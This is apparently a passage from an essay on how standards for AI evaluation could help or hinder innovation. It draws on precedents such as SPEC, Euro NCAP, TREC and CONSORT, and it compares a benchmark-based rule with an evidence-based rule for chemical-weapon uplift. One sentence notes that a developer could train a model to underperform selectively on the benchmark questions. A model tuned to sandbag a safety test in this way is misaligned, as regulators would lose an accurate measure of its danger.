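The effect of a standard also depends on its purpose. *The Economics of Standardization* (Swann, 2010) describes a common classification into four types, one of which is measurement. *Standards and innovation* (Blind, 2022) uses nearly the same list but replaces measurement with knowledge sharing.

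| Type | Example in AI evaluation | How it can help later innovation | How it can hinder it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A rule for calculating margins of error | Inventors can prove that a new product is better | People neglect whatever it leaves out |
| Compatibility | A shared log format | Users can replace one part and keep the rest | Its owner can restrict who uses it |
| Minimum quality | A pass threshold | Buyers trust unfamiliar products | Small companies can't afford to comply |
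| Variety reduction | One task set for everybody | Wider use makes each test cheaper | Very different methods attract little investment |

Swann's account of measurement fits ImageNet well. Customers may doubt an inventor's claims, but an independent measurement is harder to dismiss, as AlexNet's error rate was for sceptics. His example of variety reduction is shoe sizes. A limited range makes shoes cheaper for most people, but anyone with unusual feet can't buy a pair off the shelf. Similarly, a hospital or a carmaker might find that a standard set of AI tasks suits other organisations much better than it suits them.

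Swann notes that established companies can gain from an unnecessarily strict quality standard if meeting it costs newcomers more than it costs them. According to Blind, reducing variety tends to encourage small improvements to the chosen technology and discourage radical alternatives.

A task set belongs to two of these types at once. It is a measurement standard for people who build models, and it could help them show that an unfashionable model performs well. It is also a variety-reduction standard for people who invent tests, because it leaves less room for rival tests. The claims that benchmarks promote innovation and that they suppress it may therefore both be true, if the first is about model builders and the second is about test inventors.

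Ho and O'Sullivan draw a similar distinction between performance standards, which state the result a product must achieve, and solution-describing standards, which prescribe how to achieve it and so leave less room to innovate. "The model must score below 60% on this benchmark" is a performance standard for the developer, who can build the model in any way, but a solution-describing standard for the evaluator, because it prescribes the test.

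### An order for the layers of an evaluation

Ho and O'Sullivan include a table by the US economist Gregory Tassey that links types of standard to stages of innovation. Shared terms and measurement methods help as an idea moves from basic to applied research. Quality and variety-reduction standards help as a trial product becomes a mass-market one. The table suggests fixing vocabulary early and pass thresholds late, but it describes what each type of standard is for and doesn't test what happens when an industry follows a different order.

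A more practical guide to what to standardise first is how hard a mistake would be to undo. Evaluators who choose a poor definition of "uplift" can publish a better one and say which definition each old study used. A government's poor choice of threshold is harder to undo, because it may already have kept some models off the market and let others on, and companies will have planned around it.

By this test, vocabulary should come first. Evaluators could agree on whether "an hour of work" means an hour for an insider or for a newcomer before anyone knows which time horizon predicts best. One objection is that a definition can depend on a theory. If a standard defined "capability" as what a model can do alone, a human uplift trial would seem to measure something other than capability, even where the main danger is the help a model gives people. A safer early vocabulary would give rival ideas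 separate names and leave open which one matters most.

Log formats and disclosure rules can come nearly as early. Testers often can't recover a missing setting later, and a shared format makes it easier to change methods because researchers can compare the old one with the new. But Blind notes that companies have to spend time finding and studying standards, and that beyond some point the effort outweighs the benefit. A testing company with five employees might reasonably prefer one short disclosure rule to four thorough ones.

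Procedures change as evaluators learn, so they suit provisional documents. Ho and O'Sullivan list several kinds that standards bodies use for subjects that are still developing or on which members don't yet agree. One is ISO's publicly available specification, which lasts three years. ISO can extend it once, for up to three more, and must then turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. With an expiry date, supporters have to justify keeping a procedure, whereas normally critics have to justify dropping it. But six years is a long time in AI evaluation, where FrontierMath's Tier 4 went from a top score of 5% to saturation in 14 months.

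Task sets and thresholds should generally be standardised last, because they go out of date fastest and depend on all the other layers. But if a model might help someone make a biological weapon next year, a government can't wait for evaluators to agree on procedure before it sets a threshold. If it does wait, it is in effect letting each developer choose one. A threshold set this early should have an expiry date.

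### Whether a reporting form can do harm

Disclosure rules can favour some methods even though they leave testers free to use any, because whoever designs the form has to decide what a result looks like. The simplest form has spaces for a model, a benchmark and a score. The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues replace it with a five-level path: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. This is a clear improvement for benchmarks, but other evaluation formats have no benchmark or split to enter.

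Suppose a government database required every result to fit a form of this kind. Researchers who had asked an agent to publish one iPhone app would have to call the app a benchmark and enter a success rate of 100% from a single attempt. The form would have no place for what they learned from reading the agent's record. For the trial by Hong and colleagues, it would include the success rate of the novices with AI but not the comparison group's rate, without which the first number means little.

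Some existing standards cover only part of the field. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the STREAM reporting standard for chemical and biological tests explicitly excludes randomised trials and concentrates on benchmarks. This narrow scope probably made STREAM easier to write, but it could affect what developers do, because a company can get credit for following the standard when it reports a benchmark but not when it reports a randomised trial.

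Medicine offers a better precedent. CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, dates from 1996. In 2020 researchers published CONSORT-AI, which added 14 items, such as which version of an algorithm doctors used. They kept the original items, so readers can still compare an AI trial with a drug trial. But the extension came after hospitals had been testing AI for years, and *Principles and Guidelines* finds that it still assumes a medical setting and a treatment that doesn't change.

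Nobody has shown that a reporting form has suppressed a better kind of AI evaluation. The risk seems to arise mainly when a regulator or funder ignores evaluations that don't fit the form. A form could reduce this risk with a short core section that applies to every kind of evaluation: who tested which system, what question they asked, what they compared it with, what they observed and how sure they are. Separate pages could cover benchmarks, trials with people and single case studies. This would make the results harder to rank with software, which would be appropriate for some of them.

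### Retiring a test, or tightening it on a schedule

Several organisations outside AI have kept a test in use for decades by changing it. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which computer makers founded in 1988, measures how fast computers run a suite of real programs. Its first suite, from 1989, included a program, matrix300, that spent nearly all its time multiplying tables of numbers. Companies soon improved their compilers, the software that translates programs for the machine, so that matrix300 ran several times faster on the same hardware. Most other programs gained far less, and SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite.

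SPEC has replaced the whole suite several times since. It released CPU2017 in June 2017 and stopped accepting new results for the previous suite, CPU2006, in January 2018, so companies could publish results on both for about half a year. SPEC states that no formula converts one suite's scores into the other's, so buyers can't track computer speed on a single scale from 2006 to today. They can still run the new suite on an old computer, but AI evaluators often can't run a new test on an old model because its developer has withdrawn it.

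SPEC's scoring rules also address the kind of dispute that arose over ARC-AGI-3. Every CPU2017 result must include a "base" score, for which the tester follows strict rules on compiler settings, and may include a "peak" score with settings tuned for each program. Readers therefore know which rules each score followed. SPEC's weakness as an example is that it replaces its suites slowly. Eleven years passed between CPU2006 and CPU2017, and the companies that decide when to replace a suite also sell the computers it ranks.

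Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings of new cars since 1997, announces changes to its tests well in advance. Until 2020, in its main frontal test, a car was driven at 64 km/h into a fixed barrier that could crumple. Euro NCAP then replaced this with a test in which the car and a 1,400 kg trolley run into each other, both moving at 50 km/h, partly to measure how much damage the car would do to another vehicle. Carmakers had years to prepare, which made it harder for them to complain that the change was unfair. From 2026, Euro NCAP plans to revise its ratings every three years.

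The meaning of a star rating has therefore changed over time. In 2005 the Fiat Punto earned five stars for adult protection. Euro NCAP tested the model again in 2017, and it became the first car to get no stars. The rating fell mainly because Euro NCAP had made its tests harder and had begun to combine adult protection with other areas, including driver-assistance technology, for which the Punto scored nothing. A shopper who compared a five-star car from 2005 with a four-star car from 2017 would probably have chosen the more dangerous one. Euro NCAP dates its ratings and marks old ones as expired.

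AI evaluators could copy the crash-test timetable, but they could not be as open about the tests themselves. Carmakers can read the whole crash-test procedure, and a car built to do well on it is usually safer. If AI evaluators published next year's questions, developers could train on the answers. Evaluators could still announce the date of the next revision, the kinds of task it will cover and who will decide.

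### New questions every year

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992, tests search systems. In its original main task, NIST gave research teams a large collection of documents and 50 search topics each year. The topics were new, so nobody could train on them beforehand. The teams returned ranked lists of documents, and NIST's assessors judged which documents were relevant.

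The topics varied in difficulty, so an average score from one year couldn't be compared with the next year's. In 1995 NIST cut the topics from long descriptions to about a sentence each, to make them more like real searches, and scores fell. To compare scores across years, Chris Buckley and colleagues at Cornell University kept the old versions of their search system and ran them on the new topics.

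For example, suppose last year's system scored 0.30 on last year's topics but scores only 0.21 on this year's. If this year's system scores 0.28 on the new topics, it is a third better than last year's, even though 0.28 is lower than 0.30. From such reruns, researchers estimated that search quality roughly doubled over the eight years of the task.

The same method would work with AI models that anyone can download and keep. It assumes that the new questions are harder for old and new systems in the same way. Sühr and colleagues explain the general condition, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Test takers with equal ability must have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to. This condition fails if, for example, the new questions require a web browser that the old model can't use. The old model's score then falls for a reason unrelated to the ability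 being measured, and progress looks faster than it was.

TREC also had a weakness that new questions each year didn't fix. Assessors couldn't read every document, so they judged only those that some competing system had ranked highly and counted the rest as irrelevant. A later system could therefore lose points for finding good documents that none of those systems had ranked highly. NIST ended the task in 1999 to make room for newer ones, but researchers kept using its topics and judgements for many years.

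### Revising the rules about evidence

Three US organisations of educators and psychologists publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The document describes the evidence that people should have before they rely on a test score, but it doesn't name any test or set any pass mark. Earlier versions date from the 1950s, and the organisations issued new editions in 1966, 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014.

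One revision changed the definition of validity. The 1966 edition divided it into three types: whether the questions cover the subject, whether scores predict some outcome, and whether the test measures the intended trait. Critics complained that people treated these as a checklist, and that some test makers picked whichever type was easiest to show. The 1999 edition described validity as a single judgement about how well evidence supports a particular use of a score. It listed five sources of evidence, including how people arrive at their answers and the consequences of using the test.

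This history also shows the risk of fixing vocabulary early. The terms for the three types of validity were useful, but they shaped testing for more than 30 years, partly by making validity look like separate properties.

The *Standards* don't prescribe a particular test, so a new edition doesn't interrupt any series of scores. But two exams aren't necessarily comparable just because both meet the *Standards*. Meeting them meant something different in 1970 than in 2000, and two exams that both meet the 2014 edition can have nothing else in common. The three organisations don't enforce compliance, so much depends on the judgement and honesty of whoever reviews the evidence.

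### One rule written in two ways

Suppose a government wants developers to assess whether a new model could help a novice make a chemical weapon. It considers two drafts.

The benchmark rule requires developers to run a named set of 500 chemistry questions in a named harness. A model that scores 60% or more needs extra safeguards before release.

The **evidence rule** requires developers to show an independent assessor that the model doesn't substantially raise a novice's chance of success, or else to add the safeguards. It names no test, but the evidence must have certain properties:

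- The test can still distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.
- Testers tried as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a determined user would.
- The result includes a comparison with what people can do without the model.
- The developer states the uncertainty and lets the assessor repeat the work.

In the first year, three leading models score 35%, 48% and 66%. The benchmark rule works well because each test takes a day, small companies can afford it, and anybody can see which model needs safeguards. Under the evidence rule, developers run the same benchmark but must also pay for a study with people to show what the scores mean. Both rules lead to extra safeguards for the third model, but the evidence rule takes months longer.

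By the third year, every leading model scores between 94% and 97%, and even small free models score above 60%, so the benchmark rule now requires the same safeguards for all of them. The government could raise the threshold to 95%, but on 500 questions the margin of error at that level is about 2 points either way, so chance would determine which models fell below it. A developer could also train its model to get some of these questions wrong while leaving the rest of its chemical knowledge intact. The government has to amend the rule to name another benchmark, and it may have no tested replacement. It does have three years of comparable scores, which show how fast models improved until the benchmark saturated.

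The evidence rule does not need to be amended. The benchmark no longer distinguishes between models, so the assessor stops accepting it. A developer then runs a trial on harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. Of 40 novices using the model, 10 succeed, compared with 6 of 40 without it. This is a gain of 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 27 points.

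Because the rule never defined "substantially", two assessors can follow it and reach opposite decisions. One approves the release because the difference isn't statistically significant, and the other refuses because the trial can't rule out a gain of 27 points. A developer that can choose its assessor will choose the one who approves, as companies do with auditors. The regulator also can't rank this model against another developer's, because the two developers submitted different kinds of study.

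The government could narrow this gap by requiring evidence that rules out a gain of more than 15 points. Both assessors would then have to reject the trial. But if the model gave no help and 20% of novices succeeded with or without it, a trial would need about 112 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out such a gain. Few small developers could pay for that. Choosing 15 points as the threshold also means deciding how much extra danger people should accept, and assessors would still have to judge whether the harmless tasks resemble the dangerous ones. The EU's code of practice calls for internal and external validity but doesn't name a test, so the EU's AI Office has to make similar judgements.

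A compromise would put the required properties in the law and let a regulator keep a dated list of tests that currently have them. The chemistry benchmark could be listed in the first year for 18 months, or for less time if the best models' scores became indistinguishable. Developers who used a listed test would not have to prove anything further, and others could argue that their own evidence was as good. Most would probably use a listed test, so while a listing lasted, it would influence practice almost as much as the benchmark rule. The regulator would need staff to test replacements before each listing expired. If no replacement was ready, developers would again have to persuade an assessor case by case.
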